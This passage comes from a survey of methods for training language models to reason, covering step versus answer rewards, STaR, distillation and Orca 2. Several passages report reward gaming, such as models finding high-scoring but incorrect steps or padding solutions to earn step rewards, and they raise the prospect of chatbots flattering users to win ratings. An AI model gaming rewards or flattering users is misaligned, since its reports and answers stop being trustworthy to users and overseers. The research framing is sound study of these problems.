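Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.34, which means chance alone would have produced agreement of about 80%. When annotators had to find the first major mistake in the solutions used for training, kappa was 0.915. These solutions were for harder problems, and many ended in a wrong answer, which usually follows from a clear mistake. Mistakes that leave the answer correct are subtler. One annotator marked a solution as faulty because it contained a blank line, though the researchers would have called it correct.

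Only 21 of the 91 candidate annotators passed a test in which they had to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers later removed the work of four of the 21, who agreed too rarely with the others. They had also asked annotators to write a corrected version of each wrong step, but dropped this request because they could not explain the task precisely enough. Some corrections put the result of a calculation before the calculation, which is of little use to a model that writes from left to right.

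### Reward models that checked the steps

Uesato and colleagues then added reward models, which read a solution and predict after each step whether it is correct. They trained one on outcomes, labeling every step by whether the whole solution reached the right answer, which a program could check automatically. They trained another on 9,856 step labels from the annotators, each recording whether everything up to that point was correct. Because this dataset was small, they started the second model from a copy of the first, so the two were not fully independent.

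A reward model can choose among finished solutions. The program adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer, picks the answer with the highest total and shows the best-scoring solution for it. Suppose three solutions end in 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and one ends in 14 with a score of 0.9. An ordinary vote picks 12, but this weighted vote picks 14 because its total is 0.9 and the total for 12 is only 0.5. A reward model can also supply the scores for reinforcement learning.

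| Training | Reward model and its use | Wrong answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding right answers | Outcome-trained, choosing | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Imitation | Outcome-trained, choosing | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Imitation | Step-trained, choosing | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |
| Five-example prompt, then reinforcement learning | Outcome-trained, scoring and choosing | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
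| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Outcome-trained, scoring and choosing | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Step-trained, scoring and choosing | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

The best model combined imitation with an outcome-trained reward model. It got 12.7% of answers wrong and had a trace error of 3.4%, compared with 16.8% and 14.0% for the best earlier systems. Human step labels made no clear difference to either figure. More surprisingly, the model that started from five examples, with almost no human reasoning to learn from, had a trace error of 5.5% when a reward model scored its solutions, compared with 12.4% when a program checked its answers.

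This is odd because the reward model had also learned only from checked answers. Uesato and colleagues found a likely explanation in its predictions, which matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time but the outcome labels, on which it had trained, only 77% of the time.

If a five-step solution goes wrong at step four, the outcome labels mark all five steps as wrong, while the annotators mark the first three as correct and the last two as wrong. The reward model's predictions were more like the annotators' labels. This is partly to be expected, since nothing in step one reveals a mistake three steps later. But the researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at the last step, where the two sets of labels differ only for solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake. In those cases, the reward model's predictions tended to match the annotators' labels.

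They suspect that a reward model can learn to recognize a correct step more easily than it can solve the problem itself and compare answers. If so, the reward model gave the model in training a kind of process feedback that no person had written.

Sound steps may also make it easier to tell when an answer is reliable. When the imitating model could decline the 30% of problems on which the step-trained reward model was least confident, its error rate fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. Declining the same share of problems reduced the error rate only threefold for the model trained on right answers.

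The researchers warn that these results may depend on the subject. A wrong step in arithmetic usually ruins the answer, so the answer is good evidence of whether the steps were right. A reward model trained on refund decisions would learn less about the steps. A model also has little to gain by manipulating anyone in mathematics, whereas a chatbot trained on satisfaction ratings might do better by flattering its users. The experiment supports Ought's claim that rewarding outcomes leaves more bad reasoning in place, but it could not test the larger fear that models will game the reward.

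### Eighty times as many labels

The near-tie in accuracy between outcome and step labels did not hold at a larger scale. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers collected about 800,000 step labels, some eighty times as many as DeepMind had, on solutions to MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. Labellers had to pass a 30-question test before doing most of this work. The researchers only compared how well reward models picked the right solution out of many that a model based on GPT-4 had written, and did no reinforcement learning.

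The step-trained reward model scores a solution by the probability that every step is correct, which it calculates by multiplying the probabilities for each step. Five steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.16, so one doubtful step can give a long solution a low score. Choosing the highest-scoring solution solved 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, this method solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

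That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the outcome-trained reward model had learned from about ten times as many solutions, while the researchers had chosen the solutions for step labelling because they were convincing and wrong. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers used their best reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions with either step or outcome labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. The researchers also estimated that choosing convincing wrong solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

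The OpenAI researchers think scale explains why their result differs from DeepMind's, because in their data a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels. They say step labels have a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. This doesn't contradict Byrnes, who allows that the tax might be zero or negative for current systems. He expects it to appear when AI understands things its supervisors do not, and labellers can still follow a competition problem.

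### Whether step labels contain anything extra

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcome labels really contain less of the information that a learner needs. Their method resembles working out the price of each item in a shop from a pile of receipts that show only totals. Given many solutions, each with a total score R, the learner looks for a function r̂ that scores single steps and whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. It minimises

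Σ (r̂(step 1) + … + r̂(step H) − R)²,

where H is the number of steps and the outer sum runs over all the solutions. The learner can then use r̂ as if people had labelled every step.

Jia and colleagues prove that, with n solutions, the error in predicting how well a new model will score is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C log(N/δ) / n).

Here N is the number of candidate scoring functions and δ is the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage, which is how much more often the new model takes a given step in a given situation than the model that wrote the data. Doubling the number of steps raises the amount of data this bound requires eightfold. This is a large increase, but far better than the exponential growth researchers had feared. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten steps, it is 1,024 times as likely to write the whole solution, and a bound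 that depended on whole solutions would require correspondingly more data.

They conclude that if step labels do better in practice, the likely cause is weak training methods, not a lack of information in the outcomes. But the guarantee is weaker for language models than it looks. It helps most when different attempts pass through the same situation, as when two chess games reach the same position. A language model's situation is normally all the text so far, which differs for almost every solution, so C can be enormous. Poor coverage also weakens the guarantees for step labels, so it isn't a reason to collect them.

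The paper also shows how to compute step scores from outcomes. A developer can have a model finish a partial solution many times, starting just before a step and again just after it. If the model succeeds 60% of the time before the step and 80% after, the step's score is 0.2. Jia and colleagues prove that this difference, called the advantage, is a valid step reward, while using the 80% success rate itself can lead to worse results.

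### The turn to rewarding answers

In practice, developers moved towards rewarding right answers. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became a standard part of training after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1's developers used demonstrations too. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) recount in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* that models trained by reinforcement learning alone did well on answers but wrote traces of mixed quality, so the developers added a round of supervised fine-tuning on selected traces before reinforcement learning.

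The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If five of eight attempts are right, each right one gets about +0.8 and each wrong one about −1.3. Like any outcome feedback, GRPO also reinforces wrong steps that lead to a right answer.

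*VeriGate* (2026) gives the main reason to accept this. A trustworthy program that checks answers is hard to game, whereas a reward model that scores steps is itself trained, so it can be biased or overconfident. A model that trains against it for long enough may find steps that score well but are incorrect. Ought had worried that outcome measures could be gamed, but a learned measure of the process can be gamed too.

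In a small 2026 study, *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, rewarding individual steps raised accuracy but appeared to make the reasoning worse. The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. One version was rewarded for each step that matched a calculation in the human solution, and it got 63.7% of test problems right. Another was rewarded only for the final answer and got 53.8%. The researchers' table shows that about 10 of 45 solutions were logically sound with step rewards, compared with 18 of 45 with answer rewards, although their summary says that step rewards improved the reasoning. The step-rewarded model wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves, apparently because every extra matching step could earn points. A reward that was nine parts steps to one part answer produced 27 sound solutions out of 45, with 61.1% accuracy. These results are only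 suggestive, because the study used one small model and checked only 45 solutions from each version.

Step feedback has become much cheaper because models can now learn to give it without human step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters to judge solutions. The model reasons about a solution in writing, labels each step as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the whole. Training rewards only the verdict, but it also improves the step labels, because checking the steps carefully helps the model reach the right verdict. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step or recognising that there is none, the model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on just 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. An older type of reward model, with seven billion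 parameters and trained on OpenAI's human step labels, scored 56.5.

Fan and colleagues also work out when this should fail. Let D be whether the solution is correct, Y the true step labels, Z the judge's written thoughts and R what the judge can tell before it writes anything. If the judge's verdict is wrong with probability e, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is how much information about the steps, in bits, the written thoughts must add. The terms on the right are the initial uncertainty about the verdict, the uncertainty that corresponds to an error rate of e, and the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if the step labels were known.

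Suppose the verdict starts as a coin flip, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the judge ends up wrong 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits. In mathematics the step labels nearly determine the verdict, so the last term might be 0.1, and the thoughts must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If bad steps often led to good results, the last term might be 0.5, and that minimum would fall to 0.03 bits. The results fit this pattern. When the judges assessed AI agents that search the web or use tools, where single steps are a weaker guide to success, the same training raised the share of first errors they found only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

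### What demonstrations add before the rewards begin

If most of the improvement comes from rewarding right answers, the human solutions may matter more for their layout than for their reasoning. Misra and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with a one-billion-parameter model. They planted realistic mistakes in the human solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each mistake through to the end. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

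With imitation alone, the model solved 43.6% of problems after training on correct solutions, but only 13.8% on average when every solution contained a mistake. Reinforcement learning then raised both to about 60%. Without any demonstrations, reinforcement learning reached only 35.0%.

The researchers then replaced the human solutions with eight three-line examples, each showing a single incorrect sum. One gives 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on these examples solved 69.3% of problems, compared with 60.7% for the model trained on correct human solutions. Eight examples with correct sums led to 60.9%. Wrong sums are unlikely to teach arithmetic better than right ones, so the gap between 69.3% and 60.9% is probably due to chance variation between runs. Nearly all the larger sets of simple sums, right or wrong, also led to higher scores than the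 human solutions.

In this setting, the demonstrations apparently taught the model where to put its working and its answer, while its own attempts improved its mathematics. The base model could already solve 22% of problems on a single attempt, so training had some correct reasoning to reinforce. Misra and colleagues report only whether the answers were right, so it is unclear whether a model that starts from nonsense sums ends up with more trace errors, as the DeepMind model trained on right answers did.

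Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes. They trained a model with three billion parameters by rewarding right answers on 40 puzzle-like tasks, some of them mathematical. To measure the dependence, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and recorded how much the probability of the answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the dependence fell during training. On 18 it ended close to zero, which means the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. For tasks of this kind, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first.

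The model's answers reliably came to depend more on its reasoning trace only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, presumably because the model could not do those tasks without working them out. On the other tasks, the reward did not encourage the model to use the steps it wrote. Yu and colleagues found two ways to increase the dependence. One was to add a reward for traces that affect the answer and that another model can use to work out the same answer. The other was to fine-tune the model on a small set of good traces before reinforcement learning. After this fine-tuning, the answers depended more on the trace, and the dependence kept growing while the model trained on rewards for answers alone.

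## Steps the model writes for itself

Few subjects have thousands of worked solutions like those in GSM8K, but questions with only final answers are easy to find. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can write the missing steps itself, starting from about ten worked examples.

### The loop

The developer needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and a few examples that include the reasoning. Each round then has five steps:

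1. The model reads the examples and a new question, then writes a trace and an answer. It does this for every question.
2. A program checks the answers and keeps the traces that led to a right one.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. The program keeps the new trace if it ends in the right answer.
4. The developer deletes the hints and fine-tunes the original pretrained model on all the traces kept, as if it had written them unaided.
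5. The fine-tuned model writes the traces for the next round.

The loop ends when accuracy stops rising. Without the hints, it stalls early because questions the model cannot solve never enter the training set. The hints add harder questions, since explaining a known answer is easier than finding it. Using hints this way is a simple case of instruction removal, in which a developer generates examples with guidance in the prompt and deletes the guidance before training.

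Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that is very weak by today's standards.

| Task | Examples in the prompt, no training | Trained on answers alone | STaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of one to five digits | very low | 76.3% | 89.5% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday questions, five choices) | 36.6% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% accuracy of a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and trained on answers alone. The hints helped most with addition, where one round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. On GSM8K they made little difference, since they added traces for only 0.5% of the training questions.

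Twenty people also ranked explanations for the same correct answers. They tended to prefer the traces GPT-J wrote after STaR training to those it wrote before, and even to explanations written by people. The preference over human explanations mostly shows how hard it is to get good ones from people. In one version of the human-written set, one sentence about rivers flowing through valleys appears more than 400 times.

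### Why filtering is a kind of reinforcement learning

STaR trains by imitation, but a score decides what the model imitates. The gradient for outcome feedback weights each attempt by its score r(y), here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

E[r(y) ∇log p(z, y | x)] ≈ (1/N) Σ r(yᵢ) ∇log p(zᵢ, yᵢ | x), summed over all attempts,

= (1/N) Σ ∇log p(zᵢ, yᵢ | x), summed over the kept attempts,

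where N is the number of attempts the model made. The zeros remove the wrong attempts and the ones leave the right attempts unchanged. Apart from a constant factor, what remains is the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the kept traces.

The match is exact only for the first update, because after that the attempts no longer come from the current model. STaR makes many updates on each batch. It also has the model write its most likely tokens instead of sampling at random, and the hinted traces come from a model that has seen the answer. Zelikman and colleagues therefore call their method an approximation to reinforcement learning. DeepMind trained its outcome-trained model with much the same loop, but without hints, and that model made nearly twice as many trace errors as the one trained by imitation.

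### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a shop has 4 boxes of 6 cups, and 5 cups break. The model must work out how many are left, and it writes one of four traces. The last column shows the result if training makes the model reproduce the kept traces in their original proportions.

| Trace | Chance before | Kept? | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19 | 40% | yes | 80% |
| 4 × 6 = 26, 26 − 5 = 19 | 10% | yes | 20% |
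| 4 × 6 = 26, 26 − 5 = 21 | 30% | no | 0% |
| 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 5 = 18 | 20% | no | 0% |

Training raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, but one in five right answers still comes from a faulty trace. The wrong product falls from 40% to 20% because it usually led to a wrong answer. But after writing 26, the model now always subtracts incorrectly, up from a quarter of the time before training. Training on other questions would partly correct this, because errors rarely cancel out.

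As with refund decisions, faulty traces pass the filter more often when there are few possible answers. On CommonsenseQA, a random guess is right one time in five. One question asks where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. A model that had seen hints during training argued for the airport and then answered "train station", the listed answer. It had apparently learned that the hinted answer is always right, even when its reasoning supports another. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions produce many poor traces, but leave open how to filter them out.

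*STaR* also reports an attempt to get more right answers by sampling more randomly instead of giving hints. This let in more bad reasoning, and the addition scratchpads became meaningless. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

A filter also needs answers that a program can check. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by rewarding a trace for making a reference answer more likely. It trains on questions and answers, without demonstrations of reasoning. The results depend on how the reward combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens. With an ordinary average, training can collapse into trivial or empty traces, because the easy tokens provide most of the reward even without a useful trace. Suppose that, with no trace, a model gives nine easy tokens a probability of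 0.95 each and one hard token 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.86, and a trace that raises the hard token to 0.9 lifts the average only to 0.95. The same trace raises the geometric mean from 0.60 to 0.94.

### Continuing from one's own mistakes

Self-written traces make up for some of these faults by reducing exposure bias, the mismatch between training on someone else's correct text and continuing from one's own. If a model trained on a clerk's demonstrations miscounts the days on a refund request, no demonstration covers its situation, because the clerk never miscounted. The model is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it still further from its examples, a problem researchers call compounding error.

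A simple bound shows how bad it can get. Suppose a model makes its first mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 5 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if the model always recovered at once. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace this argument to DAgger, a 2011 algorithm that lets the learner act and then asks an expert what to do in the situations the learner reached. This reduces how fast errors grow with the number of steps, T, provided that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can imitate the recovery.

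STaR gets part of this benefit because it trains the model on text the model is likely to write. But its filter keeps only attempts that reach the correct answer, so the training data includes recoveries from mistakes only when the model happened to recover by itself.

*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's own traces with those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, although its main aim was to shorten reasoning. A reasoning model wrote traces for 1,000 hard problems. A related model that normally answers without long reasoning then tried each problem with more and more of the trace as a hint. If this second model needed no hint, the training example contained almost no reasoning. If it needed only the beginning of the trace, the example kept only that part. Otherwise, the example kept the whole trace. The researchers fine-tuned the reasoning model on these examples and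 tested it on two mathematics competitions from 2025.

| Traces used for fine-tuning | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| The model's own, all 1,000 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| The model's own, only the 421 with right answers | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1's, 1,000 | 43.3% | 26.7% |

The model's own traces beat DeepSeek-R1's on both tests. Fan, Li and colleagues think a stronger model writes with different notation, level of detail and abstraction, so the student has to learn a new style and better mathematics at the same time.

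The size of the advantage is doubtful. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the gaps are just two and eight problems. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts at each problem, what appears to be the same model trained on its own traces scored 59.4% and only 32.7% on the two competitions. The HMMT score of 53.3% was therefore probably due largely to luck. For larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, a ready-made set of outside traces gave higher average accuracy than Hint Tuning (51.8% against 48.0%, and 57.2% against 50.9%), though with longer reasoning. Those models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, so outside traces may have been more familiar to them.

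Discarding traces with wrong answers, as STaR does, made the results worse. Fan, Li and colleagues suggest that a long attempt at a hard problem can teach a model to break the problem down and check its work even if the answer is wrong. The filtered set was also less than half as large, which could explain some of the difference.

### A teacher that grades the student's attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an attempt and a stronger teacher model scores every token of it. The method is "on-policy" because the student trains on text it wrote itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Ordinary distillation, which trains the student on text the teacher wrote, is like watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions a beginner will never reach. Reinforcement learning on final answers is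 like playing alone and learning only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your moves.

The teacher doesn't have to write anything. It reads the student's attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The score for token wₜ is

log p_teacher(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) − log p_student(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁).

Suppose a student working on the kettle refund gives "12" days a probability of 0.5 and writes it, while the teacher gives it 0.02. The score is log(0.02/0.5), or about −3.2. If the student had instead written "43", to which it gave 0.2 and the teacher 0.9, the score would have been about +1.5. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers the rest. On average, this reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

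The teacher mainly penalises the tokens where the attempt goes wrong. Once the student has written "12 days", "in time" follows naturally, so the teacher barely penalises it. Thinking Machines Lab shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which a student model treated as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. This resembles process feedback without human labels, although the scores measure agreement with the teacher, not correctness.

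On-policy distillation can take little compute. The developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models, started with a small model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4% using 1,800. Song and Zheng point out that the 1,800 hours exclude the compute used to build the teacher.

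Even a strong teacher can give bad guidance. When the student starts badly, the resulting text is unfamiliar to the teacher too, and the teacher's next-token preferences can mislead. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method works when the two models have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher can do something the student hasn't already learned.

### The same model as teacher and student

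When no stronger model is available, a developer can use the model as its own teacher by giving it extra information. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, put a demonstration in the teacher's prompt, then ask the teacher to answer in its own way and include its thinking. The student sees only the question. It writes an attempt, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's parameters are a slowly updated average of the student's.

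This only works if the demonstration makes the model better. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion parameters got 42% of cases right unaided and 100% with the relevant demonstration in its prompt. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's traces and found valid reasoning in all of them.

The most relevant experiment for process demonstrations used medical questions and demonstrations that contained no reasoning. The initial reasoning model answered 31.2% of the questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations lowered this to 23.5% and cut the average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, because it taught the model to imitate short replies. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens, so the model learned from the answers and still reasoned.

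Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the student on responses written by the teacher. This beat fine-tuning on the original demonstrations but did worse than correcting the student's own attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), in which the teacher sees feedback such as a failed software test, reports the same advantage for correcting the student's own attempts. These comparisons are better evidence for the mismatch than Hint Tuning, because the teacher's knowledge is the same in both conditions. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), a teacher that sees a verified solution corrects the student's attempts at mathematics problems. This beat training on teacher-written text and needed fewer tokens than reinforcement learning.

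Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. A model with 3 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, because it was not good enough at learning from a demonstration in its prompt. Some student models began their replies with phrases like "Based on the text…" when they had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it hard to get a model to write traces if it did not already do so, so the method is better at refining a way of reasoning than at introducing one.

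### What the developer no longer controls

With any of these methods, the developer gives up some control over the procedure. In STaR, the developer chooses the first examples and the filter, and the model works out the rest. On GSM8K, its traces had the same number of calculation steps as the human solutions only 53–57% of the time. When they differed, the model usually took fewer steps, sometimes because it skipped some or found another method. If the developer leaves the original examples out of the prompt in later rounds, the traces drift away from them, so Zelikman and colleagues recommend keeping them in when a consistent style matters.

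In self-distillation, the developer chooses what the teacher sees. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) uses four levels of detail: a full solution, a strategy, a general direction, or just the category of problem. A full solution sets out a definite procedure, but the student may not learn it. In one experiment that Song and Zheng review, mathematics scores often improved most when the teacher saw a worked example for an unrelated problem. Trivial examples did not help, so the content mattered in some way, but the teacher did not need the solution to the actual problem. Other experiments in the survey suggest that self-distillation is better at shortening sound reasoning than at repairing faulty reasoning. Training only on incorrect attempts shortened responses and could lower accuracy.

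Self-distillation can also narrow the range of methods a model uses. In the cups example, filtering by answers left the two successful traces in their original ratio of four to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that self-distillation can widen such a gap when the demonstrations are the model's own correct attempts, because the teacher favours outputs that resemble them. The self-distilled models matched or beat reinforcement learning on average, but failed on out-of-distribution problems that called for varied strategies. Shenfeld and colleagues, who used expert demonstrations, did not find this narrowing. Their model kept its lead even when each model had 128 attempts at a question, a condition that would have favoured a model with more varied methods.

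## Copying reasoning from a stronger model

When a model writes its own traces, the developer has little control over the procedure. A stronger model follows detailed instructions better, so in ordinary distillation a developer can tell the teacher which steps to take, collect thousands of its traces and train the student on them. In *Orca 2*, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) used GPT-4 to teach two students with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

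### A strategy for each kind of task

Microsoft's first Orca model learned from GPT-4's responses to general instructions such as "think step-by-step". But one instruction doesn't suit every task. Mitra and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which GPT-4 had to arrange five shuffled sentences into a story. GPT-4 got the order wrong both when it answered directly and when it reasoned step by step. It succeeded only when the instruction set out a method for this kind of puzzle: identify the theme, look for causes and effects, find the opening sentence, then arrange the rest.

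The best method also depends on the model. GPT-4 can directly answer many questions that a small model gets right only by working through them, so a student that copies GPT-4's usual answers may learn to skip steps it needs. The researchers therefore chose a strategy for each kind of task based on how well their earlier small model had done. The student would learn to answer some tasks directly, and to recall the relevant facts first or reason step by step on others. They sorted 1,448 tasks into 126 groups, with shared instructions for each group, and collected GPT-4's answers to about 600,000 questions.

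### Deleting the instruction

Before training the student, the researchers deleted these instructions. This is instruction removal, which they call prompt erasing. At the refund desk it would work like this:

1. The developer writes an instruction: check the date, then the condition, then the exceptions, then decide.
2. The teacher reads the instruction and the kettle letter, and writes a trace and a decision.
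3. The developer replaces the instruction with a general sentence that is the same for every task. Orca 2's began by telling the model that it was a cautious assistant.
4. The student learns to predict the teacher's trace and decision from the general sentence and the letter.

Write c for the detailed instruction and g for the general one. The teacher draws its trace z and answer y from a distribution q(z, y | x, c), and the student minimises

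−log p(z, y | x, g).

If the developer left c in place, the student would learn to carry out the procedure when someone asks for it, but might not do so otherwise. With c gone, the student has to work out the right procedure from the question. The loss is lowest when the student reproduces the average of what the teacher does under the different instructions that accompany such a question:

p(z, y | x, g) = Σ_c P(c | x) q(z, y | x, c).

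If every refund letter came with the same instruction, this average would be the four-step procedure. But if half the letters came with an instruction to decide immediately, the student would learn to skip the checks half the time.

STaR deletes hints that each give the answer to one question, whereas Orca 2 deletes instructions that give a method for every question of the same kind. In both cases the trace has to make sense without the deleted text. If the teacher writes "as instructed, I will check the date first", the student learns to refer to an instruction that isn't there. To change the procedure, the developer also has to make new demonstrations and train the student again.

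The larger Orca 2 model scored 47.5% higher on reasoning tests, in relative terms, than Meta's chat model built on the same 13-billion-parameter base. On GSM8K it got 59.1%, compared with 25.1% for Meta's model and 79.4% for ChatGPT. These scores don't show how much removing the instructions contributed, because Orca 2 had also trained on GSM8K's training problems and on millions of other answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

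Including the general sentence from training at test time raised Orca 2's GSM8K score to 65.7% and its score on one reading test from 58.0% to 70.9%. But its score on another reading test fell from 82.9% to 79.2%, and its summaries contained more statements that the source did not support. Some of Orca 2's careful reasoning apparently depended on the sentence being present.

### Style without ability

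Orca 2 built on earlier attempts to copy large models. In 2022, Ho, Schmid and Yun, in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, prompted a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters to think step by step. They kept the traces that reached the right answer and fine-tuned much smaller models on them. They called the method Fine-tune-CoT, where CoT stands for chain of thought. These are the results for a student with 6.7 billion parameters:

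| Task | Trained on answers alone | One trace per question | Several traces per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out dates | 14.4% | 60.4% | 83.8% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic problems) | 15.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 20.7% | 12.7% | 30.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.2% | 56.8% | not tested |

Students trained on one reasoning trace per question did better than students trained on plain answers on seven of twelve tasks and worse on the other five. On CommonsenseQA, the teacher got only 61.8% right, so a student that copied its reasoning had a poor example to follow, while the answer-only student learned from the correct answers to every question. Training on extra traces for the same question helped a lot. On the date task, the student scored higher than its teacher, which got 73.9%.

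A year later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues warned in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that a student model can copy its teacher's style without gaining its ability. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's responses to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general academic subjects, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

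In one example, ChatGPT and the student model both explain the difference between two learning algorithms. Each response has an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the student's is completely wrong, but a rater who doesn't know the subject would have trouble telling them apart.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues trained a student model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of one type of factual question, and it came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that type. They concluded that developers who want a broadly capable model should improve the base model instead of collecting more conversations to imitate. However, their data were mostly ordinary chatbot replies and did not include the long written reasoning that later teachers produced.

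### The long traces of 2025

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write traces that run to thousands of tokens. In a trace, the model tries an approach, backtracks when it isn't working, and tries another. DeepSeek released R1's parameters, so anyone could collect its traces.

In February 2025, Li, Cao and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 17,000 of R1's traces for mathematics and programming problems. Its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 44.6%. Adjusting fewer than 5% of the model's parameters gave similar results, which suggests that it was learning a way of working more than a large body of new mathematics.

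Other groups needed even fewer examples with the same student:

| Work | Traces | Main source of traces | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7% |
| Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1* | 1,000 | Google's Gemini | 50.0% |
| Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO* | 817 | several models and human experts | 57.1% |

Muennighoff and colleagues also made s1 reason for longer at test time. When the model was about to stop, a program added the word "Wait" and made it continue, which often led it to check its work. This raised the score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems.

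These small sets of examples were carefully selected. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their thousand examples from 59,000 questions, favouring hard problems from varied subjects. A model trained on a random thousand did much worse. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and used strong models to discard the easy ones. They also sorted reasoning traces into five grades by how well the traces were organised, explained and checked. Training on the best grade gave an AIME score about 15 percentage points higher than training on the worst.

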